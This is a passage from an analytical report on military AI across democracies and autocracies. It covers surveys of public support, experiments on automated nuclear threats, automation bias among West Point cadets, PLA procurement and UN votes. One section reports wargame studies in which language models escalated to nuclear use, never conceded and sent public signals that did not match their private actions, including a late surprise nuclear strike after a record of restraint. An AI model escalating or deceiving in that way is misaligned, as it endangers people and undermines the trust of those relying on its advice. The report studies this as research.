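| France | 5.18 | 4.79 | 0.38 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.12 | 4.66 | 0.46 | 4.31 |
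| Germany | 5.11 | 4.62 | 0.49 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.01 | 4.58 | 0.44 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 4.91 | 4.34 | 0.57 | 3.89 |

The fully autonomous weapon got the lowest score in every country, but its score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Every other use scored above the midpoint in every country. Voters in these democracies might therefore resist only fully autonomous weapons, and not very firmly. Jungherr and colleagues point out that the resistance might be stronger if the question had described an attacking weapon instead of a defensive one.

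China is the only autocracy in the sample. Its public is the most supportive overall and distinguishes less between lethal and non-lethal uses than the British, German or American public does. Authoritarian rule may not explain this smaller gap, because the gap is smaller still in democratic Taiwan and in Spain. Taiwanese respondents also rated the autonomous weapon slightly higher than Chinese respondents did. When the AI went from suggesting attacks to carrying them out alone, support fell by 0.42 points in China, more than in Taiwan, Spain, Italy or Finland.

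Military danger does not explain the ranking well either. Taiwan and Finland both have reason to fear a powerful neighbour, yet Taiwan is near the top and Finland near the bottom. Within some countries, fear of a particular rival does seem to matter. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, though the associations were small.

The strongest predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI in general is good for society. A one-point increase in perceived benefits was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support, after adjusting for age, education, gender and other attitudes. Willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17 points. People who worried more about AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed something so powerful. Moral objection to machines that kill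 barely predicted support for the six uses as a group, although it did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon.

These results explain part of the difference between countries. The average Chinese respondent scored 0.87 points higher than the average British one on perceived benefits. Multiplying that by 0.45 gives about 0.39 points, half of the 0.78-point difference in their overall support for military AI. The Chinese government might have created some of this optimism by promoting AI and limiting criticism of it. But Taiwan, which has a free press, came second on perceived benefits, so such optimism hardly requires censorship.

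Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support in this sample is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. Regime type, or any other national characteristic, can therefore directly explain at most that 5 per cent.

### How far to trust the national averages

Comparing national averages assumes that a score of 5 means the same degree of approval in every country. Jungherr and colleagues tested this assumption statistically. The six questions failed the test as a single scale and only just passed when split into lethal and non-lethal scales, so the researchers treat the national averages as approximate. One question about the benefits of AI asked whether it would help parties communicate with voters, which must mean something different in a one-party state.

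The gap between scores for lethal and non-lethal uses is somewhat safer to compare across countries, because a national habit of choosing high numbers would raise both scores. But a habit of avoiding extreme answers would still shrink the gap, and Chinese answers were unusually close together. The Chinese gap is about a quarter of the standard deviation of Chinese answers. Measured the same way, the French gap is similar and the gaps in Taiwan, Spain and Italy are smaller, so China looks even less exceptional.

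Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their armed forces. When Ipsos asked how far they trusted China to behave responsibly in the world, their average answer was 6.17 out of 7, whereas Americans gave the United States 4.64. The high Chinese score could reflect patriotism or caution. The questions about AI referred to "the military" rather than the PLA, which may have made honest answers easier. Caution would not affect the gap if it raised all six scores equally, but if people felt particularly obliged to approve of weapons, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

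The share of people who felt unable to judge any of the six uses is a poor test of whether people answered candidly. It was 6.6 per cent in China and 28.5 per cent in France, but it was also low, at 7.2 per cent, in Taiwan, where people can criticise the military freely. People who fear the authorities might also find it safer to approve than to claim no opinion. Researchers could learn more from a list experiment, in which people say how many items on a list they object to but not which ones.

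Missing answers distort the European figures too. People who did not judge any of the six uses tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI. The averages in the table leave these people out and so probably overstate public support, most of all in France.

None of this shows whether governments take notice of public opinion. Chinese leaders may care about it more than outsiders expect, and elected leaders can ignore it when a programme is secret. The sample also excludes Russia, Israel, India, Turkey and Ukraine, and including any of them would make a comparison of regimes more informative.

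### Automated nuclear threats

Experiments on politicians are especially valuable because members of the public rarely make decisions in a crisis. After two larger experiments on the British public, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 117 British Members of Parliament (MPs) to test their theory that a state can make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, humans control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO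 missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the threat under human control.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
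|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. Automation made the threat more effective, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defiance, depending on the version. Support may have been this high because NATO had promised to defend Estonia and many people thought Putin was bluffing.

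Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first experiment that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might allow a human to override the computer. After the change, the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' result fits the theory less well. In theory, a machine strengthens a threat by convincing the target that a launch is more likely. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought voters would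 more readily forgive them for giving in to something unprecedented. This explanation would apply only to politicians who answer to voters, or at least to some audience at home, but the experiment did not test it.

The effect on MPs is also small: nine percentage points of 117 is about ten people. To get useful results from such a small group, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each MP both versions in random order. This increases statistical power, but it also makes the difference between the versions obvious, so some MPs may have answered differently because they thought they were supposed to.

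The state making the threat was always Putin's Russia, so the experiments do not compare regimes. Participants might have reacted to Russia's large nuclear arsenal, its history of nuclear threats or its semi-automated launch system from the Cold War as much as to its form of government. The people under threat were always British, so it is also unclear whether officials in an autocracy would react the same way.

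Schwartz and Horowitz told everyone that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was real. This isolated the effect of automation itself, but it also removed the stage at which regimes might differ most, which is proving that the system exists.

An experiment on regime type could use an invented country and randomly describe its government as elected or authoritarian. But British participants might still assume that the democracy was a friend and the autocracy an enemy, so the researchers would have to specify the same alliances, arsenal and past conduct in every version. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly held constant details such as the outcome in Ukraine and the strength of Russia's forces.

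Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automating a nuclear threat increases the backlash against the state that makes it. They had expected automation to alarm the British public and increase support for military spending, but found no significant difference between the automated threat and the one under human control. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their article, includes a third group that read a vaguer threat with no explicit mention of nuclear weapons. People who read the automated threat were more alarmed and more supportive of military spending than that group. An explicit nuclear threat may therefore provoke most of the backlash, with automation adding little. However, participants were already close to the maximum level of alarm, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest additional effect.

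### Soldiers who take advice from AI

Most military AI advises a person, who makes the decision. That person may accept bad advice from the machine (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or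 still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered 9,000 adults in China, Russia and seven democracies, including the United States, Japan and Sweden. To make the two groups similar, they selected people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

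In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In many of those rounds, the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Using only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. By either measure, the cadets were misled less than half as often.

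The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to whether the source had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source's description was reassuring and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds respectively.

Algorithm aversion was about equally common among the cadets (44 per cent) and the public (45 per cent). Both figures are probably too high, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone whose correct answer the AI supported had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected good advice. The 702 participants each played five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 1,560 rounds should have included advice. The analysis covers 1,592, which suggests that it left none of them out.

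Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helps to explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets know that lives may one day depend on their use of such systems, and West Point teaches all of them about AI. But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. This difference in skill may also help to explain the cadets' resistance, because people who can do a task themselves need advice less than people who are guessing, who may follow any hint.

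The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this, and the groups still differed after it. However, knowledge of AI did not predict who would be misled, which counts against the idea that AI lessons protected the cadets. A general habit of checking, or simply more effort, could explain the result just as well. The adjustment also cannot remove the effect of timing. The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

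Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI may rely on it more than those with the least or the most. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for those with the least experience and knowledge of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. This measure counts switches towards good advice as well as bad, so a higher figure means more reliance on AI but not necessarily more errors. Still, an army that gives its soldiers only a brief introduction to AI might increase their reliance on it without improving their judgement.

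All the cadets were American, so the study cannot compare soldiers from different regimes. The public sample includes people in Chinese and Russian cities, but Kahn and colleagues pool all nine countries, and the main analysis by Horowitz and Kahn adjusts for country without comparing democracies and autocracies. The Chinese and Russian participants were also civilians playing an online game, so any difference in their answers would show little about how their countries' armies work.

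The theories about authoritarian armies concern whether an officer who spots a bad recommendation will follow it anyway because a general has praised the system, which this design does not test. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that an army's standing orders could require too much trust in AI even if no individual soldier is biased. Researchers could test the effect of a general's praise by telling some participants that their commander had endorsed the system and asking them to answer under their own names. They could run the same test in several countries' military academies. If coup-proofing matters, the commander's endorsement should increase obedience to bad recommendations most in countries whose rulers fear their own armies.

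Getting permission would be difficult, and the armies that refused would probably include those with the most to hide. Non-commissioned officers and experienced commanders in democracies would be easier to recruit. Surveying them would also test whether the West Point result holds beyond the 45 per cent of invited cadets who volunteered in exchange for a small amount of course credit.

### Language models as national leaders

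People answering a survey question usually make one decision, but in a real crisis each side reacts to the other repeatedly. Wargames can reproduce this, and researchers now run some of them with language models instead of human players. The results are relevant because governments may consult such models in a crisis, and because some researchers hope the models can stand in for human leaders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two influential studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. According to Payne, they also failed to represent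 meaningful differences between opponents. A model with that flaw would be of little use for studying whether leaders behave differently towards democracies and autocracies.

Payne objects that such research has usually relied on single decisions or simple payoffs, in which players cannot build a reputation. He therefore had three models play longer games against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models from all three companies have since replaced the ones he tested.

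The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leadership that tolerated risk. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

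At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude reached or passed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule intensified a choice that was already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, even when it was losing badly.

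Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without one, it mostly held back and lost every time to the other models. In games with a fixed final turn, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games against them. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning all of its games without one and a third of those with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, such as one in which a regime was fighting for survival, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

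The models' public signals matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time. Claude reliably did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint in one game, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, when Gemini had predicted a conventional one. Threats in these games led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. In signalling theory, by contrast, credible threats are a way to avoid war.

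The results are best taken as a warning about using these models as advisers, particularly because a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may behave very differently when a scenario includes a deadline. They do not show that believable threats are dangerous among human leaders. The simulated leaders could not die, lose an election or face a mutiny, and a model may treat nuclear weapons as just another way to win. No experts played the same games, so there is no human benchmark. The percentages are also based on only 14 appearances per model.

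### The nationality of the model and of the state

A government worried about foreign AI might ask whether a Chinese company's model would give more aggressive advice than an American one. Payne's tournament did not test this, since all three companies are American. But the three models differed so much that comparing just one of them with one Chinese model could be misleading. A researcher could find a large difference in either direction, depending on the American model and the scenario.

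To attribute a difference to nationality, researchers would have to test several models from each country and find that they differed more between countries than within them. The models should have similar abilities and release dates, since a weaker or older model may escalate just because it reasons poorly. Researchers should also test each model in both Chinese and English, because a Chinese model tested in Chinese and an American model tested in English differ in language as well as origin.

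Such a test would still measure only the companies' public products. Armed forces can retrain a model on their own doctrine or instruct it to favour caution, and an army in one country can use a model released in another. The model's behaviour in a crisis may then depend more on how officers configured it than on where it was built.

A model may also make different choices when the prompt describes a state as a democracy rather than an autocracy. Payne's invented states differ in technology, conventional strength and appetite for risk, but he did not set out to vary regime type. A direct test would run the same crisis many times and change only the description of the government. Real country names would make the test more realistic but its results harder to interpret, because a name like "Russia" also implies a nuclear arsenal, a geography and a long history, as it did for the British MPs.

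Suppose a model attacked in 50 per cent of runs when the prompt described its state as an autocracy and in 30 per cent when it described a democracy. Ten thousand runs would measure that difference precisely, but they would not be evidence about how real autocracies behave, because the sample would include no real governments. The model learned its associations from text, including journalism, fiction and political science. If those sources exaggerate how aggressive dictators are, the model will exaggerate it too.

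The same circularity affects attempts to test theories of international relations. Payne finds support in his games for several classic ideas about commitment and misperception, but the models have almost certainly trained on discussions of those ideas. Gemini's output explicitly referred to the "rationality of irrationality", a well-known argument that a leader can gain by seeming mad. Behaviour that fits a theory may therefore reflect the model's training on that theory, so it is weak evidence that human leaders act the same way.

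Researchers could test whether a model's associations about autocracies and democracies are more than stereotypes by comparing its predictions with events after its training ended. If the model predicted these states' decisions better than a simple rule, such as assuming that each state will do what it did last time, its associations would contain some useful knowledge. Crises are too rare for a quick answer, but military exercises, sanctions and routine diplomatic statements are frequent enough for a first test.

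An inaccurate stereotype could still affect real decisions. An officer who asks a model how a rival will respond to a blockade may receive a confident analysis based on the assumption that all dictators escalate, and may recommend striking first as a result. The rival's institutions would then have influenced the crisis only through the model's learned assumptions about them.

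## What doctrine, purchasing records and declarations show

Governments write strategies for military AI, buy it through contracts and sign international declarations about it. Contracts are the strongest evidence because they commit money, whereas a strategy costs almost nothing to publish. Declarations are usually non-binding, so signing one proves little. Refusing to sign may be more informative, since a government that rejects undemanding terms probably has a reason.

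### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) calls this wording deliberately loose, because people can disagree about what is appropriate.

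The firmer part of the directive is its review procedure. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who developed adoption-capacity theory and was then a Pentagon official, as saying that such a weapon needs one review before formal development and another before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive one or both reviews when the military need is urgent.

According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, but the 2023 revision kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon also declines to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Outsiders can therefore read the review procedure but cannot tell how many weapons have passed it, failed it or skipped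 it. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable provisions of Congress's defence law for the 2026 fiscal year.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue it and required a new review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have been made public by early December. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, rather than external regulators. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order put the little-known directive at the centre of an argument in Washington over whether the government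 has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions while there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A second plan, for an Autonomous Warfare Command, will test how much Congress can still control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the four-star headquarters in September 2026 to combine the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Creating a unified command requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is based on a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets a target of October 2027 for initial operations and tells officials to confer with Congress by the end of December. It adds that if Congress does not pass a law, the secretary can delegate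 whatever powers are already available. Congress formally has a check, but the executive has planned for acting without new legislation, which fits the sharp fall in V-Dem's indicator for American oversight.

### A strategy for speed

The Pentagon's current AI strategy has little of the caution that people often attribute to democracies. In a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and launched seven "pace-setting projects". One is a competition to develop tactics for and against AI-enabled weapons, another builds AI agents for battle management, and a third gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. The armed forces are to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any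 requirement not set by law. Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

It is hard to tell from this memo's attitude to risk that a democracy issued it. But the memo also shows that earlier efforts failed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. A May 2021 instruction to list the department's data in catalogues that others can use was not enough, so Hegseth repeats it and gives the armed forces another 30 days to comply.

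Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, provide evidence that American doctrine overstates the Pentagon's speed and care. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Another GAO audit found that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). China and Russia publish no comparable audits of their armed forces.

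### Eight barriers to American adoption

Steckler, a research scholar at the institute GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, wrote his study for the Carnegie Endowment. He drew on his own service and interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He chose autonomous drones as his case because they are among the hardest applications, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups. Steckler studied only the United States, so the last column of the table goes beyond his findings.

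| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Who else should face it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a drone's computer do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Every armed force |
| Cultural inertia | A general said in 2016 that more drones would take money from crewed aircraft | Any force whose senior officers built careers on older weapons |
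| Bureaucracy | One office bought a drone's airframe and another bought its munition | Any large defence ministry |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Mainly states with strong legislatures |
| Industry | American rules limit Chinese components, which raises costs steeply | Rivals of China, whatever their politics |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter flew within a year of its contract but needed six more years for clearance | Any force that tests seriously |
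| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis | Every armed force |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Forces with strict rules of engagement |

Only the political barrier clearly depends on democratic institutions. Oversight and testing depend on them in part, because courts, legislators and reporters give commanders reasons to be careful. The other five barriers would slow a large, rich, peacetime military under almost any government.

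The study describes how the Army began pairing drones with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq in 2006. A.T. Ball, the colonel in command, reported that missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time with both, against 80 per cent with either alone. In 2014 the Army began to combine Apaches with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Units started leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end, the Army was still publishing papers about its effectiveness.

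Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Theorists expect this kind of failure in dictatorships, where subordinates tell superiors what they want to hear. In this case, neither elections nor a free press corrected it for about a decade, although American institutions did let a former officer publish the story under his own name.

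The Replicator Initiative, which began in 2023, failed in a different way. The Biden administration promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, a munition that costs about $100,000 and had already struggled against Russian jamming. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. To avoid creating a new bureaucracy, the Pentagon had used the armed services' existing budgets, so the services insisted on their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

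The United States can also field weapons quickly. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company that may have only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers, though not the technical and industrial ones. Ukraine's experience supports him. Before 2022 it took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. The war is a much more likely cause of so large a cut than any change in Ukraine's political institutions, although low prices also help, since a unit can throw away a cheap drone that fails. If so, much of American slowness comes from the country's safety from attack rather than from its democracy.

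In May 2025 the Pentagon also reduced delay by cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. The argument that democracies will correct their mistakes faster depends on independent people looking for them, and these cuts removed many of the people who did.

The study's weakness is that Steckler chose examples to illustrate his categories. They show that each barrier exists, but not how often it stops a useful system or which of the eight barriers causes the longest delay.

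### What the PLA writes about itself

PLA theorists divide modern military development into mechanisation, "informatisation" (networks and data) and "intelligentisation", in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and control. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as approaching. Such documents show that Beijing considers AI important, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese units can do with it, just as Hegseth's memo is poor evidence of what American units can do.

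For about a decade, official commentaries written for PLA officers have complained of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or cope with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a retired American military attaché, gathered many such admissions in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). These admissions deserve more weight than a white paper because they embarrass the organisation that publishes them. But party leaders also use the slogan to demand harder training and stricter obedience, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the failings.

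These complaints help explain why some PLA writers have such high hopes for decision-support systems. An officer who can neither assess a battlefield nor propose a plan would welcome software that does both, but would also be the least able to notice a bad recommendation. Coup-proofing tends to produce such commanders, but so does inexperience, and the slogan can't be used to tell which is the cause in China, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

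### What the PLA buys, and from whom

Contracts provide a partial check on the doctrine. Georgetown University's CSET has studied them repeatedly. Its first study, *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. For a larger successor, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) searched the PLA's public award notices by keyword, used language models to sort the results and extract details, and checked a subset by hand. They found 2,857 AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024, though some from the first four months are missing.

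The 338 suppliers that had won at least two awards fall into three groups. State-owned enterprises are those that report state ownership. Research institutions are mostly universities and institutes. "Nontraditional vendors" are companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

Close to three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. The study's figures imply a total of about 1,600 contracts, so the nontraditional vendors won slightly under half, an average of about three each, compared with about ten for each of the other suppliers. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or institutions with established defence ties, led by the electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO.

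The notices suggest that military purchasing under China's policy of military-civil fusion works much like an ordinary market in which incumbents hold a strong position. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least once. Foreign accounts often assume instead that the policy gives the PLA smooth access to anything a Chinese company invents, especially since Chinese law can compel firms to help. McFaul and colleagues attribute the bidders' enthusiasm to subsidies, prestige, better margins than on civilian sales, and the chance of follow-on contracts that are not open to the public. They conclude that newer firms still face barriers and that it is unclear whether the policy caused their success.

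CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's requests for proposals, which describe what the buyer wants before it awards a contract. Some are for gait recognition, tools that recover deleted data, and technology that generates and detects deepfakes. The requests are very explicit, probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. This suggests that the PLA lacks easy access to civilian technology, since it would otherwise have little need to reveal its gaps where American analysts can read about them.

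The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is roughly a thousandth of China's annual military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars. The notices also exclude classified purchases. If the PLA gives most of its secret work to established state firms, as seems likely, the public notices overstate the role of newcomers. The label also overstates some vendors' independence, since many that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

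The growth in the figures is also hard to interpret. The number of awards rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study's figure for the increase is 16 per cent). The PLA may have bought more AI or published more of what it bought.

Above all, an award notice describes the start of a project, when Replicator also looked promising. Replicator's faults became public because officials talked to researchers, but a PLA officer who received a useless targeting aid could not safely say so in print. Comparing Chinese awards with American outcomes would therefore make China look better, as would comparing Chinese doctrine with American audits, to an even greater degree. It would be fairer to compare documents of the same type, such as awards with awards, but each side would still decide what to classify.

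### Russia, Britain and NATO

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and its defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch for uncrewed systems in December 2024, and a Russian officer reported in November 2025 that it existed. It is hard to tell from these steps how much AI the forces use, because Russia has hidden more of its military procurement since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

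Ukraine established its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, Russia followed in 2025, and the United States hopes to have its command working in 2027. This order matches how badly each country needed drones, not how democratic or autocratic it is. Imitation probably also contributed, since each country was watching the ones ahead of it. Founding an organisation is easier than making it effective, so these dates don't show how well each one works.

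Britain, a democracy with much less money than the United States, is a useful comparison. In its 2022 defence AI strategy it promised an "AI ready" ministry, and in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review it promised a "digital targeting web", connecting sensors to weapons, by 2027. The House of Commons Defence Committee found in January 2025 that practice lagged behind the rhetoric. Unlike the Pentagon, Britain also has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, which a House of Lords committee criticised in 2023. Both countries announce more than they deliver, and legislators in both have complained about it. This suggests that the Pentagon's size is not the only reason for its difficulties.

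Allies can avoid some of the delay by buying what another member has already developed. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, American targeting and planning software, from Palantir for its operational command. US forces later used Maven in the Iran war. NATO's procurement agency said the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, which was fast for an alliance of 32 members. But the Pentagon had started work on Maven in 2017, about eight years earlier.

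The purchase shows that headquarters staff obtained the software, but not that national armies have reorganised around it or linked their own data to it. It is also not straightforward evidence of a democratic advantage. Turkey shares the command with Norway because it belongs to NATO, while many democracies outside the alliance get nothing from the contract. In a regression, access to allied technology would look like an effect of democracy because most of America's closest allies are democracies.

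### Who signs and who votes

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The nonbinding declaration calls for legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to express concern about autonomous weapons and ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to press for progress towards an international instrument.

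| Country | Political Declaration | UN vote, 2023 | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | For | For |
| South Korea | Endorsed | For | For |
| United States | Endorsed | For | Against |
| Israel | Endorsed | Abstained | Against |
| Turkey | Endorsed | Abstained | Abstained |
| China | Did not endorse | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Against | Against |

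Alignment with Washington predicts endorsement of the American text better than regime type does. Turkey, Singapore, Morocco and Libya endorsed it, although none is a liberal democracy. Brazil and South Africa, both democracies, did not. India also did not endorse it, and voted against the UN resolution in 2023.

The 2025 vote offers a rough test of whether regime type or military power better explains states' positions. Six states voted against (Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and seven abstained (Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey). Nine of these thirteen are autocracies and four are democracies. Since the world has roughly equal numbers of each, autocracies were about twice as likely as democracies to withhold support.

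Possession of nuclear weapons is a crude measure of military power, but it separates the voters far more sharply. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states withheld support (China, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), compared with eight of the roughly 170 other states that voted. States that expect to build or face the most advanced weapons have more to lose from a treaty, whoever governs them. However, nine states is a very small sample, and a single vote can reflect a quarrel over one paragraph. Britain and France voted in favour, so military power does not determine how a state votes.

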